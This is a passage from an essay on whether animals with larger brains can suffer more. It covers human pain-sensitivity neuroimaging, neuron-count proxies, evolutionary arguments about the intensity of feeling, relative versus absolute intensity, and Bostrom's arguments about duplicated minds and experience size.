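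A much larger study has since shifted the evidence toward a link. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined six datasets covering 1,046 people from China, the United States and South Korea. In the main analysis, 399 people received identical 4-millisecond laser pulses, and their average pain ratings ranged from 0.8 to 9.9. People who reported more pain had larger responses in many brain regions, and results were similar for pressure on the fingernails. The researchers then trained a model on half of the 399 people and tested it on the rest.

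| Data | People tested | Painful stimulus | Correlation between predicted and reported pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeppli and colleagues | 101 | Heat, 48 °C | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Gim and colleagues | 124 | Heat, 47.5 °C | 0.25 |
| Zhang and colleagues, people not used in training | 200 | Laser pulses | 0.50 |
| Zhang and colleagues' model on the South Korean data | 124 | Heat, 47.5 °C | 0.32 |

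Sample size probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues drew repeated samples of different sizes from their data and found that half of the links they had detected would show up reliably only in samples of at least 280 people. Models trained on 70 people or fewer did worse than guessing the average rating for everyone. It now seems likely that people who report more pain do have larger brain responses on average, and that the 2022 study was too small to detect this.

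The link is still modest. A correlation of 0.50 means the scans explain about a quarter of the variation in ratings, and the share falls to about a tenth in the South Korean data. Adding questionnaires and simple pain tests raised the share to 36 per cent in the laser study.

These results concern activity, so they do not show that people who are more sensitive to pain have more neurons. They also complicate the choice of which neurons to count, because the cerebellum was among the regions most closely related to pain sensitivity, and it is the region people most want to leave out when comparing elephants with humans. This does not prove that the cerebellum generates pain, but it is a reason not to exclude it just because it is traditionally associated with movement.

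Zhang and colleagues also found no single pain centre. Removing any one region from the model reduced the share of variation it explained by at most two percentage points, while a model that used only one region was usually worse than guessing the average. Shriver's proposal to measure only the systems that produce valence will be hard to carry out if pain depends on many regions working together. The important regions may also vary from person to person. *Individual variability in brain representations of pain* reports that, in models fitted separately to 404 people, the weights differed most in parts of the prefrontal cortex.

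Coordination between brain regions may matter as much as how active they are. *Pain-free resting-state functional brain connectivity predicts individual pain sensitivity* used scans of people who were resting and in no pain to predict how sensitive they were to pain. It measured how closely activity in each of 122 regions rose and fell with activity in the others.

### Does an eight mean the same for everyone?

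These comparisons all rely on ratings, and two people may use the same number for different amounts of pain. Many scales run from no sensation to the strongest sensation imaginable. Someone who has passed a kidney stone may be able to imagine much worse pain than someone who has never had more than a headache. The first person might then rate a burn 4 and the second rate it 8, even if it feels the same to both.

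Pain ratings may not be evenly spaced either. Zhang and colleagues note that on the usual scale from 0 to 10, a 4 may not be exactly twice as painful as a 2. Another scale seems to avoid this problem. It places "moderate pain" at 0.172, "strong pain" at 0.354 and the most intense sensation imaginable at 1, which makes that sensation almost three times as intense as strong pain. Converting one species' pain into another's requires ratios like these, which a rating out of 10 does not provide.

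Hoeppli and colleagues argue that the differences in people's ratings mostly reflected real differences in pain. They sorted people into groups with low, moderate and high sensitivity and found that the groups did not differ in anxiety, depression or other traits that might affect how people use a scale, but did differ in how well their ratings distinguished temperatures. People with low sensitivity needed a larger increase from 43 °C before they reliably reported more pain, and people with high sensitivity needed a larger decrease from 49 °C before they reported less unpleasantness.

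The temperature test is less independent than it appears because it used the same ratings. Someone who avoids high numbers might rate 43 °C at 0.1 and 44 °C at 0.2, a difference that is hard to distinguish from noise. Someone who uses high numbers freely may rate 49 °C near the top of the scale and still give a rating near the top when the temperature falls slightly. Differences in how people use the scale could therefore produce much the same pattern as differences in pain.

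The argument from personality has also become weaker. Gim and colleagues combined 11 demographic and psychological measures from the 2022 study in one model, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.26 with people's pain ratings, although no measure was useful alone. The correlation might exist because anxiety and poor sleep make pain worse, or because they change how people describe it.

The brain scans provide some independent support for the ratings, since ratings that reflected only habits of speech would be unlikely to track the brain's response to a laser pulse. Zhang and colleagues also found that the link between ratings and brain responses was closer for pain than for touch, sound or light, which a general habit of giving high numbers would not easily explain. But they could not rule out that painful stimuli attract more attention. The ratings probably reflect real differences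 in pain, along with an unknown amount of variation in how people use numbers.

### From people to other species

These studies measured how people respond to a particular burn, cold probe or laser pulse, not their welfare range. Someone who finds a mild burn very painful isn't necessarily capable of feeling worse pain than other people. Measuring the range would require causing people the worst pain they can feel, which no ethics committee would allow.

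Neuron counts also vary too little between people to provide a good test. Suppose they had a standard deviation of 15 per cent of the average (an invented figure), and pain from a given burn were exactly proportional to the count. The average pain rating in the 2022 study was 3.92, with a standard deviation of 2.63. Differences in neuron count would produce a standard deviation in ratings of only about 0.59, which is 5 per cent of the variance. The correlation between neuron count and pain would be about 0.22, and researchers would need about 155 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If pain rose with the square root of the count, the correlation would be about 0.11 and they would need about 625 people. Both sample sizes assume exact neuron counts, which nobody can obtain from a living person.

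So the conflicting studies of brain tissue do not refute the proxy. Even if neuron number had a strong effect across species, it could easily go undetected in samples of about a hundred people. A clear positive result in people would not reveal much about chickens either. If one person had twice as many neurons as another, she would feel twice as much pain under the proportional rule and about 1.4 times as much under the square-root rule. For two species whose neuron counts differ a thousandfold, the ratios would be 1,000 and about 32.

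Human studies also can't easily separate the number of active neurons from the proportion active. Shriver cites Brian Tomasik's suggestion that a simple animal with a large share of its neurons active during pain might suffer more than a larger animal with a smaller share active. Suppose pain activates 900 of a small animal's 1,000 relevant neurons and 100,000 of a larger animal's 1 million. The larger animal has over 100 times as many active neurons, but only 10% of its relevant neurons are active, compared with 90% of the smaller animal's. In two people with brains of about the same size, whoever has more active neurons also has the larger proportion active, so their pain reports fit equally well whether pain depends on the number or the proportion.

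Researchers have looked for signs of pain that do not depend on speech. In *Neural variability reliably encodes interindividual differences in the perception of pain intensity*, Zhang, Geng and Hu (2025) analysed electrical recordings of brain activity from 633 people and found that its variability over time was related to how well people could tell different intensities of pain apart. However, a person could be good at telling them apart without feeling much pain.

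Researchers have recorded gamma oscillations, fast rhythms in the brain's electrical activity, during pain in both humans and rodents. A rhythm that strengthens when a rat is in more pain would help compare that rat's pain at different times. If it were also stronger in rats that react more to the same stimulus, it would help compare rats with one another. But the strength of the recorded signal depends on the brain's size and shape and on where the electrodes are, so a stronger rhythm in a human than in a rat would not by itself mean that the human was in more pain. Comparing their pain would first require knowing how much pain a given strength of rhythm corresponds to in each species.

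## Would larger-brained animals need stronger feelings?

Another way to compare species is to ask what feelings do for an animal. Feelings presumably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce. If a human can suffer far more intensely than a chicken, either the extra intensity is useful to humans or it arose as a side effect of something else.

Jason Schukraft's Rethink Priorities report *Differences in the Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species* describes three functions that feelings may have. They give an animal information, as when pain alerts it to a damaged leg. They let it compare things that have little else in common, such as an empty stomach and the risk of meeting a predator. They also help it learn what to seek and what to avoid.

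### What a larger brain adds

Suppose a hen has to decide whether to cross open ground to reach some grain. If her hunger has a strength of 4 and her fear a strength of 6, she stays under cover. A person in similar danger might also think about whether her children have eaten and whether there will be food tomorrow, so she may have more feelings to rank. But ranking them doesn't require stronger feelings, because strengths of 40 and 60 would lead to the same choice as 4 and 6.

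In a later post, Rethink Priorities concluded that, under hedonism, it would not be surprising if chickens and humans had the same welfare range. Human pain does not obviously provide more information than a chicken's about an injury's location, type or severity. People may be able to keep only about four items in mind at once, so they may not compare many more options than a chicken does. Humans can also work out that something is dangerous without getting hurt, so they may depend less than chickens on intense pain to learn.

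The point about working memory is the weakest of these. An animal that compares four options at a time may still face hundreds of different choices over its life, and it would need enough levels of feeling to rank them all consistently. In any case, the number of options compared at once is evidence about how many levels the animal needs, not about how intense the highest one is.

It isn't clear that larger-brained animals have more behaviour to organise. On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik quotes a tally of distinct behaviours that gives 59 for honeybee workers, 22 for moose, 44 for De Brazza's monkeys and 123 for bottlenose dolphins. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons. These tallies depend on how finely observers divide up what they see (removing dead bees from the hive counts as one behaviour), but they don't suggest that the number of things an animal has to rank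 rises with its neuron count.

### More levels or a wider range?

Resolution is the number of distinct levels of feeling within a welfare range. A brain with more neurons can encode more distinct states, so it is reasonable to expect larger-brained animals to have higher resolution. The philosopher Henry Shevlin has pointed out that the extra levels could fit within the same range (the compression hypothesis) or widen it (the expansion hypothesis).

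Rethink Priorities illustrates compression by comparing an animal that can distinguish 3 grades of pain below the worst with one that can distinguish 99. Suppose the simpler animal's worst pain has an intensity of 100 and its levels are evenly spaced.

| Animal | Grades short of the worst pain | Gap between levels | Intensity of the worst pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 25 | 100 |
| Complex, with compression | 99 | 1 | 100 |
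| Complex, with expansion | 99 | 25 | 2,500 |

Under compression, both animals' worst pains are equally bad, but the complex animal can tell a pain of 61 from a pain of 62, while the simple one can't feel any pain between 50 and 75. Under expansion, the complex animal's worst pain is 25 times as intense as the simple one's. The two could also be mixed. If the gap between the complex animal's pain levels shrank from 25 to 5, its worst pain would be 500, compared with 100 for the simple animal. So evidence that humans make finer distinctions than chickens would not show that humans can suffer more.

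The way perception generally works gives some reason to expect compression. The smallest difference people notice in a weight or a sound is often a roughly fixed fraction of the original. Suppose pain works similarly, and an animal has 10 levels of it, each 10 per cent more intense than the one below. If the animal gained 90 more levels above these, its worst pain would become 1.1⁹⁰ times as intense, or about 5,300 times. It could instead fit 100 levels into its old range by noticing differences of just under 1 per cent. Finer discrimination has drawbacks and limits of its own, but a roughly tenfold improvement in it seems easier to evolve than a 5,300-fold increase in the intensity of pain.

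The range of intensities can also grow without much resolution. Tomasik (2009), in *Sentience and brain size*, quotes a half-joking proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to redesign the brain so that it stores the intensity of pleasure as a 64-bit number. The usual format for such numbers goes up to about 10³⁰⁸ but keeps only about 16 significant digits. An ordinary human pleasure added to one near the top of that scale would be lost to rounding.

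Putting a larger number at the top of a scale doesn't by itself make a feeling stronger. A commenter on Tomasik's post observed that a computer can read the same string of ones as −1 or as 4,294,967,295, depending on a convention, and that two programs using different conventions might do the same thing. Anyone who claims that larger brains have wider ranges of feeling has to identify what in those brains makes the feelings more intense.

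### The cost of intense feeling

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed that intense feelings take a lot of energy, so natural selection should leave animals with roughly the weakest feelings that will still motivate them. Tomasik points out that this is a problem for the idea that intensity grows with brain size. Large and small animals alike need to eat, mate and avoid predators, so it is unclear why large ones would need much stronger feelings to do so.

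Tomasik suggests two possible replies. The first is that a brain with more neurons may produce more intensity for the same energy. Strong feelings would then take less energy in a large brain, but this would not explain what they were for. The second is that larger-brained animals may have more options and need more levels of pleasure and pain to choose among them. This supports a wider range of feeling only if the extra levels extend the range rather than divide it more finely.

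The commenter who raised the point about computer numbers also doubted that energy is the main constraint. In his view, animals with stronger feelings would respond badly to their surroundings because they would give too much weight to the latest result and too little to earlier ones. A bear with overly strong feelings might give up honey after one bad sting, even if its previous twenty raids had gone well. If so, natural selection would limit how strong feelings become even if they used no energy.

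Both arguments assume that natural selection keeps feelings close to what is useful, but human depression gives some reason to doubt that. Schukraft's report for Rethink Priorities describes sadness as useful, because it can improve some kinds of memory and decision-making and attract help. It describes depression as apparently maladaptive, because depression destroys motivation and tends to damage the relationships that would bring help. If people can suffer that badly without any benefit, then we cannot work out how intense feelings can get from what they are for.

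Feelings might also become more intense as a by-product of other improvements. Rethink Priorities mentions the possibility that the mechanisms behind feelings are linked to capacities such as memory, so that improving one strengthens the other. If animals then overreacted to everything, selection could correct this by weakening their feelings, or by making their behaviour less sensitive to feelings that stayed strong. The functional argument does not show which would happen, and it would not apply to engineered feelings.

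### Does intelligence make pain worse?

Schukraft argues that intelligence is a loose bundle of separate abilities, and that many of them could make pain either better or worse.

Memory and anticipation can ease suffering or add to it. A patient who knows that a painful procedure will last ten minutes can look forward to its end, while an animal with no sense of the future cannot. But the patient can also lie awake the night before, and someone who gets migraines can dread the next one on a day when nothing hurts. Sahar Akhtar, whom Schukraft quotes, speculates that the worst-off animals may be those with only a rudimentary sense of time, because they would know enough to fear pain but not enough to take comfort in its ending. If she is right, the pain from a given injury would first increase with intelligence and then decrease, and no formula that always rises with neuron count would describe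 it.

Understanding could likewise ease suffering or worsen it. Someone getting a vaccination knows what the needle is for, while a dog may feel alarmed or betrayed as well as hurt. But people tend to judge pain as more severe when they think it is unjust, although researchers have not established that the sense of injustice is the cause. An animal that cannot think about fairness would lack this extra source of distress.

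People who are better at ignoring irrelevant stimuli tend to be less sensitive to experimental pain. This suggests that animals with little control over their attention might feel more pain from the same injury, though the finding is modest and only compares people with one another.

Most of these examples concern how much a particular injury hurts, but a welfare range depends on the worst an animal can feel. Understanding makes a vaccination easier to bear, but it doesn't protect people from every kind of pain, so it may leave their worst possible suffering unchanged. Abilities that add new kinds of suffering, such as fear of death, are more likely to extend the range. Even these might not, because extreme pain can leave a person unable to attend to anything else. Rethink Priorities infers from this that human experience may be most like that of other animals when pain is at its worst.

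Emotions that do not depend on physical pain could still take people below that point. Schukraft cites a 2011 study in which people with severe depression lost about 80 per cent of their well-being, nearly twice the loss associated with extreme pain or discomfort. A species that could not become depressed might then have a narrower range than ours, but it is hard to say which species those are. In one experiment, researchers exposed fruit flies over several days to unpleasant vibrations that the flies could not control. These flies consumed much less of a sweet reward than other flies did, which resembles the loss of interest in depressed people. It is unknown whether flies feel anything like human depression, but the experiment makes it risky to assume that only large-brained animals can have such states.

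Having a wider variety of feelings also doesn't imply having more intense ones. Humans probably have feelings that chickens lack, including some connected with friendship and parenthood. Over a year, losing a friend may be worse than breaking a leg, but it need not be more intense at any one moment.

Schukraft discusses several other evolutionary pressures on the intensity of feelings that have no simple connection with brain size. Predators pick out injured prey, so prey animals may have evolved to hide their pain or to feel less of it. In very social species, visible distress brings help, and some researchers think that because crying out was useful, humans came to feel pain in situations that are not painful for other primates. Two species with similar neuron counts could therefore experience the same injury quite differently.

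None of these arguments produces a numerical estimate. In *The Intensity of Valenced Experience across Species*, Schukraft called the research quite speculative and regretted that he could not better quantify how likely he thought various claims were. His analysis is most useful as a reason to distrust any general rule that smarter animals suffer more, or that they suffer less.

### Can simple animals feel extreme pain?

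The animal advocate Matt Ball has written that even if insects are conscious, their most intense sensation would be "the palest hint of a feeling". Schukraft thinks this is hard to reconcile with what feelings are for, since a barely noticeable pain would give an animal little reason to act. He also doubts the opposite view, that simple animals have only extremely intense feelings. Intense pain distracts people and can incapacitate them, so an animal constantly in intense pain would make poor decisions. His argument is compatible with a simple animal feeling mild pain most of the time and agony occasionally.

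Some writers on animal ethics think many simple animals can feel agony. They point out that suffocating fish thrash and lobsters struggle when boiled, much as a person would. They argue that mild discomfort would not reliably produce the drastic action an animal needs to survive. Animals that learn slowly may also need stronger pain. If an animal is bad at picking up weak signals, a pain that would teach a human to avoid something might not teach the animal to avoid it.

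The argument from learning has gaps. Schukraft notes that learning may depend more on how regularly a pain follows an action than on how much it hurts. An animal whose experience runs faster might also learn the same lesson from a briefer or less intense pain. Some researchers expect short-lived animals to be less sensitive to pain because they have less time to use what they learn. But these animals would still benefit from intense pain when death was close. A short-lived insect might therefore have few levels of pain without a low maximum.

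Welfare Footprint researchers, who estimate how long animals spend at different intensities of pain, have argued that simple animals need not feel agony. A dramatic reaction does not show how intense the feeling is. Reflexes can be fast and violent without any feeling, and a conscious animal could react strongly to a weak feeling if the reaction were easily triggered. An animal with few competing motives can also manage with few levels of pain. If extreme pain requires extra energy or more complex circuits, natural selection should favor producing the same behavior without it.

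They treat range and resolution as independent, which gives four possibilities for the earliest animals that could feel:

| | Few levels of pain | Many levels of pain |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow range** | Mild, coarse signals are enough to guide simple behaviour | Fine distinctions evolve before strong pain does |
| **Wide range** | Pain is intense but crude, like an alarm | Any brain complex enough to feel can already feel agony in fine detail |

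The researchers do not claim to know which of these is right. A wide range with few levels would make sense if a simple brain could amplify a signal using little energy, for example by releasing chemicals that affect many neurons at once. A narrow range would make sense if amplification took a lot of energy. The researchers suggest measuring how much energy different animals use to process pain, but high energy use could reflect fine distinctions as easily as intense feelings.

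The assumption that stronger pain needs more neural resources is also uncertain. It draws on evidence that more pain goes with more activity in the same kind of nervous system, as in brain scans of people exposed to different temperatures. That doesn't show that a worm would need as much activity as a human to feel equally intense pain.

Even if the assumption is right, it gives only limited support to using neuron counts as a measure of how intensely an animal can feel. The maximum intensity could have risen early in evolution and then levelled off once brains reached a certain complexity. A mouse and a human might then have similar ranges of intensity, while an earthworm would have a much narrower one.

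### Is intensity relative to the animal?

If behaviour depends only on how an animal's feelings compare with one another, evolution could produce the same behaviour with very different intensities. If every pleasure and pain an animal feels were one tenth as intense, it would still prefer the same things in the same order. This would answer Schukraft's objection to faint feelings. An insect's worst pain could be faint by human standards and still motivate the insect, because all its other feelings would be fainter.

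Schukraft finds it strange to combine strong motives with faint feelings. Someone in extreme pain normally wants very much to escape it, and we would think something was wrong with a person who was desperate to avoid a mild pain. Anyone who attributes this combination to insects therefore needs to explain why their motives are so much stronger than their feelings. A defender could answer that the two still match within each animal, because an insect, like a human, is most strongly motivated by its own strongest feelings. Schukraft's examples only show that motivation and intensity go together in creatures like us.

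Tomasik thinks a few pain signals might matter a great deal to an animal whose brain produces few signals of any kind. On the website Reducing Suffering, he imagines Harry, a human who feels a pain in his knee while doing jumping jacks to music, and Sam, a snail who is moving towards something that sexually arouses him when an experimenter shocks him.

| | Pain signals | Pleasure signals | Pain relative to pleasure | Behaviour |
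|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry at first | 500 | 500 | 1 | Unsure whether to stop |
| Harry a minute later | 50 | 500 | 0.1 | Keeps exercising |
| Sam | 50 | 5 | 10 | Recoils |

Harry's fading knee pain and Sam's shock both involve 50 pain signals, but Harry barely notices his knee, while the shock may be one of the worst things Sam can remember. If intensity depended on the number of signals, the two would hurt equally. Relative to the pleasure each is feeling, Sam's pain is a hundred times as strong as Harry's.

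Sam recoils because his pain outweighs his pleasure, and he would do so whether both were intense or both were faint. Similarly, a person who is slightly enjoying a film will still scratch a slight itch. The example therefore shows that the same signals can play very different roles in two animals, but not how much either of them suffers.

Carl Shulman, whose reply Tomasik quotes, asks what would happen if all of Harry's feelings became ten times weaker. The fading knee pain would involve 5 signals against 50 for pleasure, so Harry would keep exercising. He would lose some of his finer distinctions, because he would no longer notice the smallest pleasures and pains. He would also remember his earlier feelings and could say that they had been stronger.

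If Harry's memory is accurate, his feelings have become weaker while the ratio between his pain and pleasure at a given moment has stayed the same, so intensity is not just that ratio. Tomasik replies that Harry is still making a relative comparison, between his present and past feelings. If Sam's feelings became ten times weaker, he too would think his earlier ones had been stronger. So Shulman's example shows that intensity can change within one mind, but it does not provide a common scale for comparing Harry's feelings with Sam's.

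A harder case would be a second Harry born with the weaker feelings. He would make much the same choices as the first Harry, but he would have no stronger feelings to remember and might describe a broken leg as the worst pain imaginable. Someone who believes in an absolute scale can say that the second Harry feels a tenth as much pain as the first, while someone who believes that intensity is relative will say that they suffer equally. Only the few choices that involved very small differences could show who was right.

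Choices involving risk would not help either. Suppose a fly is indifferent between a mild shock and a one-in-ten chance of a severe one. On the usual economic method of measuring preferences, the severe shock is ten times as bad for the fly as the mild one. A human might be indifferent at the same odds between two shocks of his own. We would then know how much worse the severe shock is than the mild one for each of them, but not how the fly's severe shock compares with the human's.

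One argument against the relative view is that removing silent neurons should not make an injury hurt more. Suppose an animal has 1,000 pain neurons and an injury makes 100 of them fire. If a surgeon had removed the other 900 just beforehand, 100 per cent of the animal's pain neurons would have fired instead of 10 per cent. But the rest of the brain would have received the same signals, so it is hard to see why the injury would have hurt more. This is a good objection to the idea that the proportion matters in itself, but it is less damaging to the idea that brains adjust to their own size. In an animal that had grown up with only 100 pain neurons, the rest of the brain might have become more sensitive to each one.

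### A device with two states

The relative view judges an outcome only by where it falls on the agent's own scale, which has an awkward consequence for very simple systems. Tomasik gives the example of a branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which of two paths a program will take so that the computer's processor can start work early. If we think of it as a tiny agent whose only goal is to guess correctly, a wrong guess is the worst thing that can happen to it. The relative view then implies that a wrong guess is as bad as the worst suffering a zebra can feel. Tomasik finds this absurd, and most people would agree.

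He also passes on a more extreme version from Daniel Dewey. In a simple mind, each computation represents a larger share of all the states the mind could be in, so one might think it is more intense. A system with only two states, pain and no pain, would then feel "cosmic amounts of pain". The relative view makes everyone's worst pain equal, but on Dewey's version suffering would decrease as brains became more complex.

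Supporters of the relative view can most easily reply that a branch predictor feels nothing. Its errors would then have no intensity to compare, and intensity could still be relative among animals that do feel. This answers Tomasik's example, but not a version in which the simplest conscious creature has only two states, neutral and pain. To be consistent, supporters have to say that this creature's pain is as bad as the worst human agony. That is easier to accept than the same claim about a circuit, though many people would still reject it.

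Tomasik considers setting a minimum level of complexity and treating every mind above it equally. He finds this unattractive because a tiny difference in complexity could take a creature from no weight to full weight, so he prefers a weight that increases gradually with complexity. This approach requires giving up the idea that only an animal's own scale matters, and someone still has to choose how steeply the weight rises.

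Anyone who uses neuron counts to estimate intensity must assume that felt intensity has a common unit across species, and that a signal in a snail adds about as much of it as a signal in a human. Anyone who treats intensity as relative must assume that the ends of every conscious animal's scale are equally far apart, or that there is no further fact about how far apart they are. Harry and Sam's behavior does not support one assumption over the other. Tomasik does not expect a discovery to settle the matter, because he thinks how to compare Harry and Sam is a moral choice about which features of a mind to care about.

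## Can a larger brain hold more feeling at the same intensity?

Even if a chicken's worst pain is as intense as a human's, the human might suffer more by feeling a greater amount of pain. Two people with equally intense headaches have twice as much pain between them as either has alone. If one mind can similarly contain more pain than another, a larger brain could have a wider welfare range without having stronger feelings.

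The main argument for this starts with two separate brains and joins them:

1. Two identical brains in pain contain twice as much pain as one.
2. Joining the two brains into a single mind does not change the total.
3. A mind with twice the hardware can therefore contain twice as much pain.
4. Larger animal brains are like several smaller brains joined together.

If all of this were right, a neuron count would measure how much feeling a brain can hold. Few people dispute the first step. Most of the disagreement is about the second step. The fourth is doubtful for separate reasons.

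### Two brains in the same pain

In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) asks whether two brains in identical conscious states have two experiences or share one. He calls the first answer Duplication and the second Unification. Under Unification, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, because the copy's experience would already exist.

Bostrom finds Unification implausible, especially if the universe is infinite. Chance would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so under Unification nobody could ever cause or prevent any pain. Unification also implies that your brain might start producing experiences at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain has ever been in, and stop again at 10:34.

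Unification would also make it harder to learn from observation. If the radiation left over from the Big Bang has a temperature of 2.7 K, far more observers will measure 2.7 K than 3.1 K, so our own reading of 2.7 K is good evidence of the true temperature. But if each possible experience existed only once, as Unification implies, both readings would be equally common in an infinite universe, whatever the temperature.

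The only defence of Unification that Bostrom found in print was by Zuboff, who imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching pieces until the brains have changed places. You don't seem to cross the table at any point, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity, and that there are two experiences at every moment regardless of who ends up where.

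Even counting minds is difficult under some theories of mind. Functionalism identifies a mental state by its causes and effects, whatever the system is made of. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, argues that if someone made an exact copy of a person, standard functionalism would imply that there were three minds, or perhaps only one, instead of two. He thinks this is absurd enough to abandon standard functionalism. A functionalist could instead look for a better rule for counting minds, but it would have to cover joined brains as well as separate ones.

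### Splitting a wire

To find out when one mind becomes two, Bostrom imagines splitting a computer in half while it runs a program. He assumes that a digital computer running the right program would have experiences. This one is built from copper wires, and no current crosses an imaginary plane running lengthwise down the middle of each wire. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into that plane, then pulls the two halves apart and adjusts the power supply so that each half has the same current and voltage as the original. Doing the same to the memory and logic gates produces two computers running the same program.

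The process starts with one mind and ends with two. Bostrom concludes that the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because imagining a plane cannot create a mind, and neither can moving two computers that already work independently. Before the insulation, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have flowed through the lower half. Afterwards, each computer would carry on by itself, and if the two received different inputs, they would compute different things.

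However, the insulation does not change what any of the current does. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes how this could support weighting minds by size. If adding the insulation does not change the total amount of experience, each half of the divided computer must have half as much as the original. The original then had twice as much experience as a computer with wires half as thick. Tomasik himself leans towards Bostrom's view that the thickness of the wires matters little or not at all.

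The table compares the two views, counting the pain in one thin-wired computer as 1 unit.

| Arrangement | Pain if the second mind needs independence | Pain if joining preserves the total |
|---|---|---|
| One thin computer | 1 | 1 |
| Two thin computers, far apart | 2 | 2 |
| Two thin computers, touching but insulated | 2 | 2 |
| Two thin computers joined along every wire | 1 | 2 |

People have conflicting intuitions about whether dividing a brain should preserve the total. Tomasik notes that it would be odd if cutting a large painting into four pieces made it four times as valuable. But he also imagines a scientist who moves half of someone's brain into another body, after which both halves adapt and live as separate people. The two would get two votes, and most people would probably give the pair more moral concern than they gave the original person.

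Another argument for preserving the total is that otherwise dividing a brain would have the strange effect of first raising the total capacity for feeling and then reducing it to zero. If someone could rebuild a human brain as several small animal brains, the total would rise, but further division would eventually leave loose cells that felt nothing. This is not incoherent, however. Similarly, a gardener can turn one plant into ten by taking cuttings, but will have none if the pieces are too small to grow.

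Bostrom's conclusion depends on what the parts of a system could do separately, so extra hardware alone is not enough to add experience. Suppose an engineer doubles every logic gate in a computer but merges the outputs of each pair before they reach the next pair. The computer still runs only one program, and disconnecting one gate from a pair would change nothing. Bostrom thinks this adds no experience, because a single gate does too little to support a mind. If the engineer keeps lengthening the separate stretches of circuit between merges, one of them eventually becomes complex enough to have an experience of its own, and parts of the original experience then exist twice.

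The change can also be gradual if the insulation is imperfect and lets each signal across with some probability. If the probability is high, the halves act as one computer, and if it is zero, they act as two. Bostrom doubts that a second mind suddenly appears at a precise probability, so he suggests that there could be a fractional number of minds in between.

He argues that the same issue arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. An unreliable logic gate might give the right output 99 per cent of the time. If every gate happened to work correctly during one run, the computer would go through the same steps as a reliable one. But the less reliable the gates were, the less the run would be like a real execution of the program and the more it would be like a coincidence. Such a system might produce 0.85 of a mind.

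If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3 in this sense, the person does not notice any change. There is less pain in the way that one person's headache is less pain than two people's headaches. Bostrom is wary of calling this a difference in intensity because we can feel a change in the intensity of a pain.

### Does redundant hardware count?

Tomasik also quotes Almond, who thinks the thickness of the wires does matter. Almond considers a case similar to Bostrom's and concludes that, other things equal, a mind has more value if its hardware has more redundancy.

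A puzzle about probability gives some support to this view. In the puzzle, you know that you are a simulated person about to open a box. A billion computers are running identical simulations in which the ball inside is red, and one is running a simulation in which it is blue. Many people would expect to see red. But the billion computers differ physically in small ways, such as a switch being at 11.964 volts in one and 11.985 volts in another, and it is not obvious which differences matter when counting copies. It may therefore be arbitrary to count a billion computers with thin wires separately but count one computer with very thick wires as a single copy.

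Someone could reject the first step by saying that identical copies count only once. Red and blue would then be equally likely, even though a tiny change to each of the billion programs would make them all count and make blue extremely unlikely. Bostrom avoids this by counting every separate computer. He can also explain why a thick wire doesn't count as many copies, since its parts cannot compute independently. The puzzle therefore supports counting copies but not the extra metal in a thicker wire.

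### One body with two brains

Evolution would change two brains sharing one body. Suppose a person's brain is duplicated, and both copies receive the same signals from the senses and send the same commands to the muscles. If each copy feels as much pain as the original, there is twice as much pain. But the muscles also receive twice the signal, so the person overreacts to everything.

There are two ways to restore normal behaviour without removing a brain. Each brain could feel half as much pain from the same injury, which would bring the total pain back to the original amount. Or each could feel as much pain as before but react to it half as strongly, which would leave the total doubled. With *N* copies, the total could be anywhere from 1 to *N* times the original.

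That range is too wide to be useful. At one end, brain size makes no difference, and at the other, feeling is proportional to it. A natural compromise is to divide the adjustment equally, so that feeling per injury and reaction per feeling both fall by a factor of √*N*. The total is then

*N* / √*N* = √*N*

With 100 copies, this gives ten times as much feeling.

The answer depends on how one divides the path from injury to reaction. Researchers can distinguish the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness, so one could divide the path into three steps instead of two. The injury produces a sensation, the sensation produces unpleasantness, and the unpleasantness produces a reaction. If each step weakens by the same factor, that factor is the cube root of *N*. Two of the reductions come before the unpleasantness is felt, so the total unpleasantness is the original multiplied by only the cube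 root of *N*. With 100 copies, that is about 4.6 times the original instead of ten, for the same person and the same injury.

The extra brains might also evolve other functions, with one copy still responding to injuries and the other 99 handling memory or vision. The total amount of pain might then stay the same even though the brain was 100 times larger.

### Experience size

Another proposal, which does not depend on duplicate hardware, is that experiences can differ in size as well as intensity. An experience here is everything one subject feels at a moment, including sights, sounds and sensations from the whole body. Some philosophers call the space in which all this appears the phenomenal field. Experience size is how far that field extends.

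Closing one eye gives some idea of what a smaller field would be like. Part of the scene goes dark, and it is hard to pay attention to the dark part while the other eye is open. If a surgeon restores sight to a patient who was blind in one eye, the patient's visual field gets wider, though it does not double, because the two eyes see much of the same scene. The objects the patient could already see don't shrink to make room.

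How much of the phenomenal field can hurt at once is separate from its resolution, such as the number of distinct levels of pain a person can feel. Similarly, laser surgery that sharpens someone's sight adds detail without widening the view.

Bodily sensations work similarly. Someone who puts on weight has more skin but no more sensory neurons, so putting her arms in an ice bath should feel about as unpleasant as before. Someone who has recently lost an arm and has no phantom sensations from it has a smaller field of bodily sensation. If both people lie in an ice bath, the cold may feel equally intense everywhere they can feel it, but the person who lost an arm has less cold sensation in total.

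A person with aches in both arms feels better when the left arm stops aching, even though the right arm hurts as much as before. This suggests that the quantity of feeling matters for welfare, as well as its intensity.

In the simplest version, one divides the phenomenal field into parts and adds up the feeling in each:

*W* = *s*₁*h*₁ + *s*₂*h*₂ + … + *sₙhₙ*

Here *W* is the welfare in the whole experience, *s* is the size of a part, and *h* is how intensely good or bad that part feels. If a field has ten parts of size 1, each at −4, the total is −40. A field with five such parts totals −20, although the pain is equally intense in both.

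The proposal requires only that the whole experience gets worse when one part feels worse and no other part improves. The badness of the parts doesn't have to add up, so two equally bad aches might be only 1.5 times as bad as one.

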